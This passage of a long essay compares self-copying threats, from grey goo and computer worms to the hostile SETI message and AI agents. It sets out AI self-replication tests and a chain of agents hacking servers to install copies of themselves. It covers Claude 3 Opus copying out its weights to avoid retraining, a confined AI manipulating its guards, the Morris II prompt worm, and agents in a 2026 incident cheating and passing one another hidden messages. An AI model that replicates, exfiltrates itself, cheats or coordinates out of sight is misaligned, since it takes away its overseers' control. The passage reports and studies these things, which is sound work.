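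The replicators would also have to travel. Carried from a single starting point by winds of ten metres per second, they would need about a month to reach the whole planet. An attacker could cut this to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Scarce materials might also slow them. Living things contain little sulphur compared with the replicator designs of the time, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

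Heat is harder to avoid. The Earth can only get rid of the heat from all this chemical work by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Freitas balanced the two sides:

4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ = *P* + *E*/*t*.

In this equation, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* its surface temperature in kelvins, *ε* a number for how well the surface radiates and *σ* a physical constant. *P* is the power arriving from the Sun, *E* the waste heat from the final doubling and *t* the time that doubling takes. The shorter *t* is, the hotter the planet gets. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. On that assumption, goo that kept the warming to about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster goo would be easier to detect from orbit, and much faster goo would burn the material it feeds on.

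Most of the doublings would be over before this heat was noticeable. In one of Freitas's cases, the goo could reach the heat limit within hours, when it weighed 50 billion kilograms, or only 0.001% of the mass of living things. The last seventeen or so doublings would then take about seven months, and the defenders would have to act in that time.

Freitas concluded that watchful defenders could detect every scenario early, but one scenario leaves them very little time. Solar-powered replicators that floated in the air and built themselves from its gases could block 1% of sunlight after about 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days. If people noticed the replicators only at 1%, they would have about three and a half hours before all sunlight was blocked. Better dust monitors might give more warning. To remove the replicators, Freitas proposed launching robots that do not copy themselves from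 a million sites, carrying nets that could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. He assumed the robots were already built and in place.

Members of the Extropians' mailing list began discussing the paper within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns about those numbers. Another contributor thought the battle plans "aren't twisted enough" for a real arms race, and expected advanced manufacturing to produce jet fighters and nuclear weapons well before anyone fought with microscopic robots.

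Drexler later argued that nobody had a good reason to build the dangerous kind of machine. He and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in 2004. As Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper showed that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. A factory can make the parts for another factory, so output can still grow exponentially. But its machines are fixed in place and depend on prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and they cannot run on what they find in the environment. If people cut off the supplies, *K* drops to zero.

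Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could deliberately build a free-living replicator, but they thought it would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and they considered ordinary weapons a more pressing problem. Their argument is convincing about accidents but less reassuring about an attacker that can persuade people to supply what it needs, as the archive does at the High Lab.

### What an intelligent attacker changes

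Slammer had only 376 bytes of code and spread faster than any human defender could respond, so an attacker hardly needs intelligence for speed. Staniford, Moore and colleagues later simulated a version of Slammer that started with a list of all its victims. It reached 95% of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds, according to the abstract of *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004). In that case, somebody does all the thinking before the release, when compiling the list.

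Intelligence matters more when something goes wrong. The first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, infected few computers because a faulty random-number generator made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. Six days later, a version that a person had corrected appeared and spread across the internet. An intelligent worm could have detected that its copies kept failing and repaired itself.

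An intelligent attacker can also find new kinds of victim, which increases *N*. Slammer could infect only computers with one particular flaw, and it could spread no further once it had found them. The Nimda worm of September 2001 used at least five methods, including email, shared folders and openings left by an earlier worm. These got it past many firewalls, the barriers between an organisation's network and the internet, but its makers had chosen them all in advance. An attacker that keeps discovering new flaws does not level off where the logistic curve predicts, because each discovery starts a new curve on top of the old one. The new victims need not be computers, as the Blight's use of the Skroderiders illustrates.

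Resisting removal lowers *r*. Since *R* depends on *K*/*r*, making copies last twice as long raises *R* as much as spreading them twice as fast. An attacker also needs only a few surviving copies to start again. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but by luck, computers with wrong clocks kept it going until it revived in August. Staniford and colleagues warned that an attacker could send new instructions to a worm already in place, so that it would stay dangerous after defenders had removed most of it. An intelligent program could write those instructions itself in response to the defenders' latest actions.

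Hiding delays the moment when anyone starts removing copies. A worm that doubled only once a day would take more than 16 days to infect 75,000 computers, compared with a couple of minutes for Slammer, but it would infect just as many if nobody noticed. Staniford and colleagues thought that a slow worm disguised as normal traffic could arguably take over more than ten million computers. Freitas expected a malicious designer of grey goo to choose stealth too. The replicators would multiply as quietly as possible until there were enough of them, then stop copying and attack, much as the Blight does at the High Lab.

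Copies that coordinate waste less effort. Slammer's copies did not coordinate, so they attacked computers that were already infected and blocked one another's traffic. Copies that divided the search for targets could avoid most of this. But coordination speeds up the spread only up to a point, and it requires the copies to communicate, which gives defenders something to look for.

The largest possible change comes from using what the attacker captures. For Slammer, a captured computer was just another place to send packets from. An intelligent attacker could use it to think, and might then find flaws faster as it grew. *K* would no longer be constant. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it rose in proportion to the number of captured computers, so that *K* = *c* · *I* for some constant *c*. Then

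d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*², which gives *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *c* · *I*₀ · *t*).

Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a day, the second takes half a day and the third a quarter, and the formula reaches infinity after two days. A real attacker would run out of computers to infect, but this is roughly the runaway growth Clemmensen described to the Extropians in 1996. The equation doesn't prove him right, because the growth depends on how much faster an attacker finds flaws as it gains computers. If a thousand times as many computers find flaws only twice as fast, the growth is much closer to Slammer's.

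Whoever controls a million computers can also read the private records on them and send false messages in their owners' names, as Staniford and colleagues pointed out. Copying a password file takes no intelligence, but deciding whom to deceive and how does.

### What still limits it

An intelligent program has to be much bigger than Slammer. If one needed 100 gigabytes, a figure chosen only for illustration, a connection of 100 megabits per second would take over two hours to send it once. The same connection can carry more than 30,000 copies of Slammer every second. *K* could then be at most 1/8,000 per second for the larger program, and defenders who took an hour to clean a computer would keep *R* below 0.5. That response was hopeless against Slammer, but it would stop this program. The program could send small, simple agents ahead of itself, as the Blight does with the frigate, but the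 intelligent part would still spread slowly.

Physical limits apply to clever attackers too. Networks have a maximum capacity, and machinery gives off heat. A more intelligent design for grey goo might waste less energy, but Freitas knew of no design that came close to the theoretical minimum. Even a clever attacker would have to wait for experiments to finish and for signals to arrive from other stars.

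Defenders may have similar tools. Freitas gave a condition for a force of defending robots that do not copy themselves. If each attacker copies itself every *τ* seconds, and each defender needs *d* seconds to find and disable one, the defenders can hold the attackers' numbers steady when

*G* ≥ (*d*/*τ*) · *B*,

where *G* and *B* are the total masses of the defending and attacking robots. This is the earlier removal condition again, except that it counts the defenders. With a copying time of 100 seconds and 10 seconds to disable each attacker, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If the attackers learn to hide and *d* rises to 1,000 seconds, the defenders need ten times the attackers' mass. And because *B* grows while *G* stays the same, a force that is large enough this morning may be too small by the afternoon.

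Freitas thought defenders with equal technology would have the advantage while the attackers were still multiplying. The defenders could prepare in advance, they would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the attackers stop copying and start destroying, they too benefit from destruction being easier, and preparation is the only advantage the defenders fully keep. Preparation takes a lot of equipment and power. Freitas calculated that the defenders would need a thousand cubic metres of microscopic robots running on ten gigawatts to inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year.

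Freitas and Merkle later repeated that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort. They argued that banning the research would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might develop them. The computer scientist Bill Joy had objected in *Wired* in 2000 that a shield powerful enough to stop grey goo might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Vinge's Countermeasure does similar harm, killing trillions of people as it saves the galaxy from the Blight.

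Good tools also help only if people use them, and Slammer's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for about six months. The worm was easy to block because few important services used the same port. Moore and colleagues observed that if it had come through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself. An intelligent attacker can look for systems that people cannot do without, while a mindless worm is limited to the opening its author gave it. Equal intelligence on both sides therefore does not make the contest even. The attacker can choose where and when to begin, and needs only one unfixed flaw. The defenders own the machines and can disconnect them, provided they notice in time and can tolerate the disruption.

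### Berserkers, swarms and the Blight

Other self-copying threats in science fiction vary in intelligence. Fred Saberhagen's berserkers, introduced in a 1963 story, are enormous automated warships left over from an ancient war. Their orders are to destroy all life, and they repair themselves, build more of their kind and go on fighting long after their makers have vanished. In that first story, the decay of radioactive atoms helps determine the machine's tactics, so an opponent with a perfect copy of its program still could not predict its next move, though everyone knows its goal. Berserkers do spare some people to study or use, including collaborators known as "goodlife".

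Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society run largely by benevolent superintelligences, mention hegemonising swarms. These are outbreaks of self-copying machines, similar to grey goo but able to travel through space, that try to turn everything they reach into more of themselves. In *Surface Detail* (2010), the Culture has a specialist service that treats them as pests to be controlled. The swarms are a nuisance rather than a catastrophe because their opponents are cleverer, better equipped and already watching for them, whereas the Beyond has no such service when the Blight wakes.

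| Threat | Goal | Adaptability | Treatment of victims | How well people can understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo | None of its own; its design makes it copy itself | Very low, unless copying errors let it evolve | Uses them as material and fuel | Almost completely, given its design |
| Computer worm | Whatever its author intended | Low; a person usually has to release a new version | Uses their computers to spread, and may steal or destroy data | Its method, well, once experts have studied the code; its author's purpose may stay unknown |
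| Saberhagen's berserkers | To destroy all life | High in tactics; the goal never changes | Kills them, but keeps some to study or use | Goal obvious, next move unpredictable |
| Banks's hegemonising swarms | To turn everything into more of themselves | Varies between outbreaks | Uses them as material | Usually well enough for experts to contain them |
| The Blight | To regain its dominion | Very high in method; the goal seems fixed | Takes them over and uses them, or destroys them | Many of its aims are clear, but it deceives observers and nobody knows why it wants dominion |

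## Can instructions from an unknown source be followed safely?

When *A Fire Upon the Deep* begins, the Blight is only a set of recipes, and the researchers at the High Lab build everything else in the hope of getting rich. A worm, by contrast, needs a running computer to start from, and a berserker needs a working ship. The argument behind this doesn't depend on the novel's physics. Written instructions need no upkeep from their author, they last as long as the medium that holds them, and a radio signal can carry them between stars at the speed of light. A finder who expects to gain enough from following them will supply everything else.

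Most people who have studied this danger were thinking about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Much like the archaeologists at the High Lab, anyone who received a long message from another star would have a text of unknown purpose, no way to question its author, and a strong wish to see what it could do.

### From A for Andromeda to the SETI hacker

The astronomer Fred Hoyle and his co-writer John Elliot used the idea in *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television series. According to Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, it was the first science fiction about downloading an alien artificial intelligence, and it came only a year after the first radio search for alien signals. In the story, scientists receive a program and plans for a computer to run it on. They build the computer, and it produces a genetic code from which they make a living being in the form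 of a young woman. She and the computer then design advanced technology for the military. People are suspicious at first, but they want the technology too much to stop. The main characters eventually realise that the computer is hostile and destroy it.

Each stage provides the means for the next, as at the High Lab, and nobody has to agree to the whole plan at the start. Hoyle and Elliot's characters are luckier because they understand the machine while they still have time to smash it.

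The roboticist Hans Moravec added self-propagation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In his version, a program received from space deceives its hosts, copies itself millions of times, and uses the planet's resources to transmit itself to more victims. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), the characters worry that a machine described in a message from space is a weapon, but they build it anyway and find that it is a means of transport.

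Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, brought the worry into the scientific literature with *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), which compared harmful signals to biological contamination from space and proposed ways to decontaminate them. The SETI League, an organisation of SETI enthusiasts, likened his proposal to the precautions NASA took with the first Moon rocks in 1969. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea the most bizarre "movie-plot threat" to date in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, published on Schneier on Security.

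The weakest part of Carrigan's case is his fear that a signal might infect computers directly, as a virus does. Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, pointed out that a hacker on Earth either studies the target program beforehand or learns from how it responds. A sender many light-years away can do neither, so it has to guess how unfamiliar computers work without finding out whether any guess was close. Even with several assumptions in the sender's favour, Leech estimated that trying every way of seizing control of one program would take about 80 million years of transmission. The sender would then need harmful code in a machine language it had never seen.

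Carrigan's second paper, from 2006, makes a better argument. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports that he estimated a desktop operating system at about one gigabyte and an education through graduate school at one to ten gigabytes. At 100,000 bits per second, the rate Leech attributes to him, one gigabyte would take about 22 hours to arrive and ten would take a little over nine days. Carrigan concluded that a message could easily be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent.

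A reader who commented on that article distinguished a virus from a Trojan horse. A virus must exploit a flaw in a particular kind of computer, so a signal that worked as one would be strong evidence of a hoax from Earth. A Trojan horse doesn't need a flaw, because its sender describes a computer, supplies a program for it, and relies on the receivers to build the computer and run the program. Leech's calculation doesn't apply to the Trojan horse, which is the case that resembles the Blight.

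### How a sender could recruit its victims

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gives the fullest account of such an attack in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018). He lists Vinge's novel among the earlier versions of the idea and describes a message with five parts: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the sender's language, bait, plans for a simple computer, and a program. Only the program is essential, and the other parts help the receivers run it and make them want to do so.

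Turchin thinks the sender could begin with pictures, transmitted line by line like early television. Anybody who can receive radio signals must know about components such as resistors and capacitors, so the sender could show each component beside a symbol for it and then use the symbols to draw a computer's circuit. The computer could be extremely simple, because even a simple one can run any program with enough time and memory. The receivers could also simulate it on a fast computer of their own instead of building it.

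The sender might offer cures, cheap energy, power over other nations, protection from a supposed enemy, or access to a galactic library as bait. The offer of power is probably the hardest to resist, because it works even on people who distrust it. If one country has the message, its rivals cannot tell whether it is secretly running the program, and they may decide to run it first. Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) gives precedents for such rivalry, from the Byzantine Empire's theft of the secret of silk to nuclear espionage in the 1940s and 1950s.

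Turchin also argues that hostile messages might be common even if hostile civilisations are rare. He estimates that humanity uses about a hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages to the stars. A civilisation captured by such a program might use most of its resources this way, as living things do for reproduction, and so send about ten million times as many messages as an uncaptured one. If there were one captured civilisation for every ten million uncaptured ones, captured civilisations would send half of all messages.

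The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that a first attack has succeeded, which is in doubt. Turchin also acknowledges that strong selection among attacks would fill the sky with powerful signals from many sources, and astronomers have not seen any. In his conclusion, he grants that the conditions for an attack are "not very probable" and that people may regard the risk as minor. He still wants precautions because the result could be human extinction.

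### The computer on the Moon

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, asked whether enough care could make any message safe.

1. People can print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper. It might frighten or demoralise them, but it cannot attack their computers.
2. A long technical message is different. The sender may have compressed it, in which case the receivers must carry out a decompression procedure with billions of steps. Nobody can do this by hand, so a computer has to execute instructions that the sender wrote.
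3. The receivers can isolate the computer. Hippke and Learned put it in a box on the Moon and let readers add whatever safety devices they like, including remote-controlled fusion bombs.
4. Suppose the message turns out to contain an artificial intelligence that offers to answer questions. The researchers have to talk to it, since otherwise they would gain nothing by running it.
5. It offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity in return. This seems a reasonable price, but the researchers are now trading with it, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. The cure might consist of plans for microscopic robots that nobody understands.
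6. If the researchers refuse, it can work on them one at a time. A guard whose daughter is dying may accept a private offer. It may claim to be in terrible pain, or somebody may leak the secret and start a public campaign for its release.
7. If there is some chance of escape in every period, it will escape eventually, and the worst result would be human extinction.

Hippke and Learned conclude that no one can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, so the receivers must either destroy it or accept a risk.

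Like Vinge when he argued against confinement, they assume that the captors will keep acting on advice they can't check. They also assume that the program is more intelligent than its captors and can learn to manipulate a species it has never met. They cite earlier work on confining AI to support the claim that confinement fails, but they don't test that claim themselves.

The seventh step needs more than they give it. If the chance of escape is *p* in every year, the chance that the box holds for *n* years is

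(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls towards zero as *n* grows. With *p* at 1%, it drops below one half after 69 years. But *p* may change. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of escape never exceeds 2%, however long the experiment lasts. The keepers can also use the bombs after a week. Eventual escape is certain only if they never end the experiment and the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly. Hippke and Learned could answer that the risk would more likely grow as the prisoner learned about its keepers, and that those who had received one cure would hardly want to stop.

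Hippke and Learned have shown that nobody can guarantee safety. Hardly anything people do comes with that guarantee, and they don't require one here. They think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read the message.

### Why checking every step is not enough

Examining each instruction before carrying it out is not a safe substitute for the prison. What the finished system does depends on how the steps combine, so a set of instructions can contain no objectionable step and still produce something that nobody would have agreed to build. The researchers at the High Lab thought they were doing something like this examination.

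A harmless example from arithmetic is a rule that takes any whole number above zero, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Both parts of the rule are easy to understand, and a child can check every step. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Mathematicians believe that every starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it.

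No method of inspection can always determine what a computer program will do, and this can be proved. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever erase a disk. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, erases the disk if the checker predicts it won't, and stops without erasing anything if the checker predicts it will. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Alan Turing proved a theorem of this kind in 1936, about whether a program will ever stop.

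The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, so a cautious inspector could reject everything she cannot prove safe. She would have to reject a program she couldn't check even if it promised to cure cancer. Her proofs would also cover only the kinds of harm she had thought to define. And a hostile author can choose a design that is hard to analyse, whereas ordinary programmers usually want others to understand their work.

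Testing the finished system helps only if it behaves the same way afterwards, and a system that learns or responds to its surroundings may not. Inspectors also need tools they can trust. The High Lab's tools came from the archive itself, so a flaw in the early recipes could hide a flaw in the later ones.

### The case for reading the message

An attack of this kind seems unlikely, because it requires a hostile sender within range that can fit a dangerous mind into a message strangers could decode. Turchin adds that the sender's ships must be much slower than light, since otherwise it could come in person. This is a good reason not to worry much about SETI, but it is little help in deciding what to do once a long message has arrived. By then we would already know that somebody exists and can reach us, which are the most doubtful conditions.

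Refusing to follow unknown instructions could also mean losing something valuable. Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, told Cooper that concern about harmful signals is "legitimate" but that aliens might also send something like a large language model, which would give people great insight into their world. Turchin describes a case where running an unknown program would be sensible. If a civilisation has only a 1% chance of surviving by itself, and the program is equally likely to save it or destroy it, running the program raises its chance of survival to 50%.

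In general, the gamble makes sense when the chance that the program is friendly exceeds the chance of surviving without it. But a hostile sender can influence both estimates. One of Turchin's examples of bait is a warning about an approaching enemy, which makes the receivers think they are doomed unless they accept help. His example also leaves out the option of waiting, although he recommends it elsewhere in the article. Vinge's discarded draft, in which Straumli Realm unleashes the Blight to avoid losing a war, fits this case better than the published novel, in which the archaeologists at the High Lab were in no danger until they started building.

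The most useful reply is that people can inspect simple messages. In Heller's *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), scientists and the public worked together openly to decode a mock message of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pictures, each 359 by 757 dots, that anyone can print and look at. Heller conceded that a blind test is impossible because the sender and the receivers were all human. Messages from real aliens might be much harder to understand.

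Friendly senders who had thought about the problem would presumably keep their messages simple, as the reader at Centauri Dreams suggested. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to do the same and send text, pictures and music, but never code. A long program would then be a warning sign. But even a simple diagram can give instructions for making something dangerous. In *Pluribus*, the television series that prompted Cooper's article, the signal contains instructions for a virus, which harms nobody until scientists make it. Studying a message is therefore much safer than doing what it describes, provided that people can study it without running it.

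### What the protocols of 2026 leave out

The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the main rules for SETI researchers in 1989 and revised them in 2010. Its SETI committee began another revision in 2022. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 responses. The academy's resulting *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* is dated 1 June 2026. Turchin proposed very different rules in 2018.

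| Question | Turchin's proposals, 2018 | The Academy's Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may know where the signal comes from? | Only the discoverers and a small trusted group | Everyone, once the discoverers have confirmed it |
| Who may see the contents? | No full publication, and no storage on computers connected to the internet | Scientists and the public; the report should include "any detected information content" |
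| May people keep receiving it? | Not if it is dangerous; a satellite should jam it | Yes; they should monitor it continuously |
| May people run its programs or build its machines? | No | No rule |
| May people reply? | No new proposal | Not before international consultations |

The Academy is cautious about sending messages but has no specific rule about building something from instructions received in one. A trap like the archive could therefore work without any reply from humanity. Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper that the new protocols do not expressly address this risk, though he thought their instructions on storing data safely would reduce it indirectly. That seems optimistic, because the instructions are mainly meant to prevent data from being lost or altered, and keeping copies in at least two places would make a dangerous message harder to withdraw. Garrett also doubted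 that quarantine would be enough against a very advanced sender.

Secrecy would also have problems. Garrett recalled in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026), an article on Space.com, that news of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before publication, as did news of a candidate alien signal that turned out to be radio interference from Earth. Turchin observes that if the source were known, even a private dish one to three metres across might pick up a strong enough signal. If the secret leaked after a few weeks, it could start the race Turchin fears, while open publication would at least let independent experts look for danger.

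But the Academy could keep its openness and still adopt Turchin's rule against running programs or building machines from a message, perhaps allowing exceptions after international consultation, as it already does for replies. Like the rest of the Declaration, the rule would have no legal force. It would mostly help people who wanted to be careful, by telling them where to stop before they had something to gain from continuing.

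## Have AI systems begun to copy themselves or spread?

Unlike the Blight in its archive, an AI model already runs on computers people have built. It consists of files, and the most important ones hold its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has these files can copy them. But a model would spread as the Blight does only if AI agents running on it made the copies themselves and the copies kept running without human help.

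### What a copy would need

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, divides self-replication into four parts. An agent would have to obtain its own weights, get hold of money or computing power, install a working copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running where people cannot easily shut it down.

The first part is harder for some models than others. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an agent running on one of those would have to get the files out of the company's systems.

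The copy then needs a computer to run on. Renting a single processor powerful enough for one of the smaller capable models costs $1–2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). At that price, running a copy continuously for 30 days would cost about $720 to $1,440. The copy would have to earn the money, persuade somebody to pay, or break into a computer that somebody else is paying for.

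An agent also has to complete all four parts in sequence. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. As with a worm, the spread dies out unless each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it.

### Testing the parts one at a time

RepliBench has 65 tasks grouped into 20 kinds. In one task, the agent sets up a bitcoin wallet and sends a payment. In others, it has to open an account with a cloud provider, pass the kind of identity check that banks use, or move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. The task closest to Vinge's idea tests whether the agent can install copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy can then do the same. The institute ran the tasks in a sealed environment and, where it could, replaced outside services such as payment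 companies with simulations.

None of the seven models in the first round could do every part. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of test, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring is more lenient than it looks, because the institute counted a success if any one of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass slightly more often than not. This is a fair measure of what an attacker could get from a model by trying repeatedly, but it is less useful for judging an agent that may get only one attempt before someone notices.

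The models were good at clearly defined jobs such as choosing and renting a suitable computer. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Models also sometimes claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, stopped after noticing they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical, so some failures may not show a lack of ability.

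According to the AI Security Institute, a model that cannot do the individual tasks involved in replication probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all separately might still fail to put them together.

Scores on these tests rose quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. Models did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running, which a system would have to do to spread like the Blight.

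### Copying a whole model

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models could copy themselves, and that AI had crossed a red line. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that a mid-sized open-weight model succeeded in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues point out that the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent could install a copy of itself, and left out most of what would make spreading difficult.

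Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of potentially dangerous AI abilities and tendencies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. On replication, they considered the Fudan follow-up and RepliBench, found that the two pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence "speculative". That rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The two studies disagree less than the rating suggests, because the Fudan group gave its agents access they would otherwise have had to obtain, while RepliBench was designed to measure the obstacles to obtaining it.

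Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025, and the most informative test came later. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested breaking in and copying together. They put an agent on one machine and connected it to a second, which ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. They counted the attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions.

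Models often refused. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which makes sense for measuring ability. The last column below gives the rates with refusals included.

| Model running the agent | What it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, smaller) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
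| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

In the tests behind the highest figure, 81%, the agents installed another developer's model, Qwen, rather than copying themselves, because Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights. Any resulting copies would have had Qwen's abilities, not Claude's. The jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is still striking because the task was the same.

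In a further experiment, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B. The agent broke into the next machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instruction. The first copy did the same, and so did the second. The agents made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

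This meets the definition of self-propagation, since each copy helped make the next. But people had told the first agent to copy itself and had supplied the targets one at a time, and nobody was defending the machines. Real servers would have had several layers of protection and would rarely have left login details where these machines did.

How far such a chain could go outside the laboratory depends partly on how often copying succeeds and how soon someone notices. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would need about three attempts on average to produce one successor. At 6%, the rate for the larger Qwen model at the third link of another chain, it would need about 17. Each successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, so a copy would seem to have plenty of time. But an agent that takes over an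 expensive processor would probably attract attention sooner than a typical intruder, as Sandberg warned the Extropians in 1996.

The shortage of suitable targets is a bigger obstacle. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much as the Slammer worm, and it can run only on a server with powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test whether an agent could do it. They expect this to become easier as capable models shrink and more companies buy the processors. The smaller Qwen models can already run on high-end consumer hardware.

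The experiment did not test the last of the four requirements either. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so it doesn't show whether they could have survived an attempt.

### Would a model try?

All of these agents copied a model because somebody told them to. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have looked for situations that might lead a model to try to copy itself without a direct order.

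One way to test for self-replication is to put an agent in charge of a computing service and then make the job difficult. In a 2025 study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to reclaim resources. Results from such tests are hard to interpret, because a competent human administrator would also start extra copies of an overloaded service. It would be more worrying if the agent kept making copies after someone had set a limit.

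Another approach is to give the model a reason to escape. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it an opportunity, it tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. Uuk and colleagues count this as weak evidence of self-preservation. Greenblatt's team had designed the situation to provoke the behaviour, which depended heavily on what they had told the model, and the model may have been acting out a role. Whether a model was acting would make little difference to the victim of a real escape, but it matters for predicting how often escapes would happen.

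Air and colleagues expect the pressure to grow because companies are training agents to pursue longer tasks. This is again the argument from instrumental convergence, and it is still a prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it can no longer delay a model's release.

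### A worm made of text

A worm can also spread through AI systems without copying a model. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one made of text, which they called Morris II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. When an AI-powered application read the text, it led the application's model to pass it on to other applications, whose models did the same. These applications look up stored documents before they write, so a stored copy of the text could take effect later.

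Sullivan guessed in 1996 that civilisations in the Beyond fear advanced messages because reading one also means running it. Morris II works on this principle, since a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. Air and colleagues rightly treat it as a different threat from a model that copies itself. The models stay where their owners put them, and the owners pay for the computing power. The text that spreads can no more adapt than Slammer could.

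### The Hugging Face incident

The event that looked most like something from Vinge's novel happened in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and three outside investigators published their own in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one of the investigators came from another research group, Redwood Research.

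OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could leave one another messages through a service they all used.

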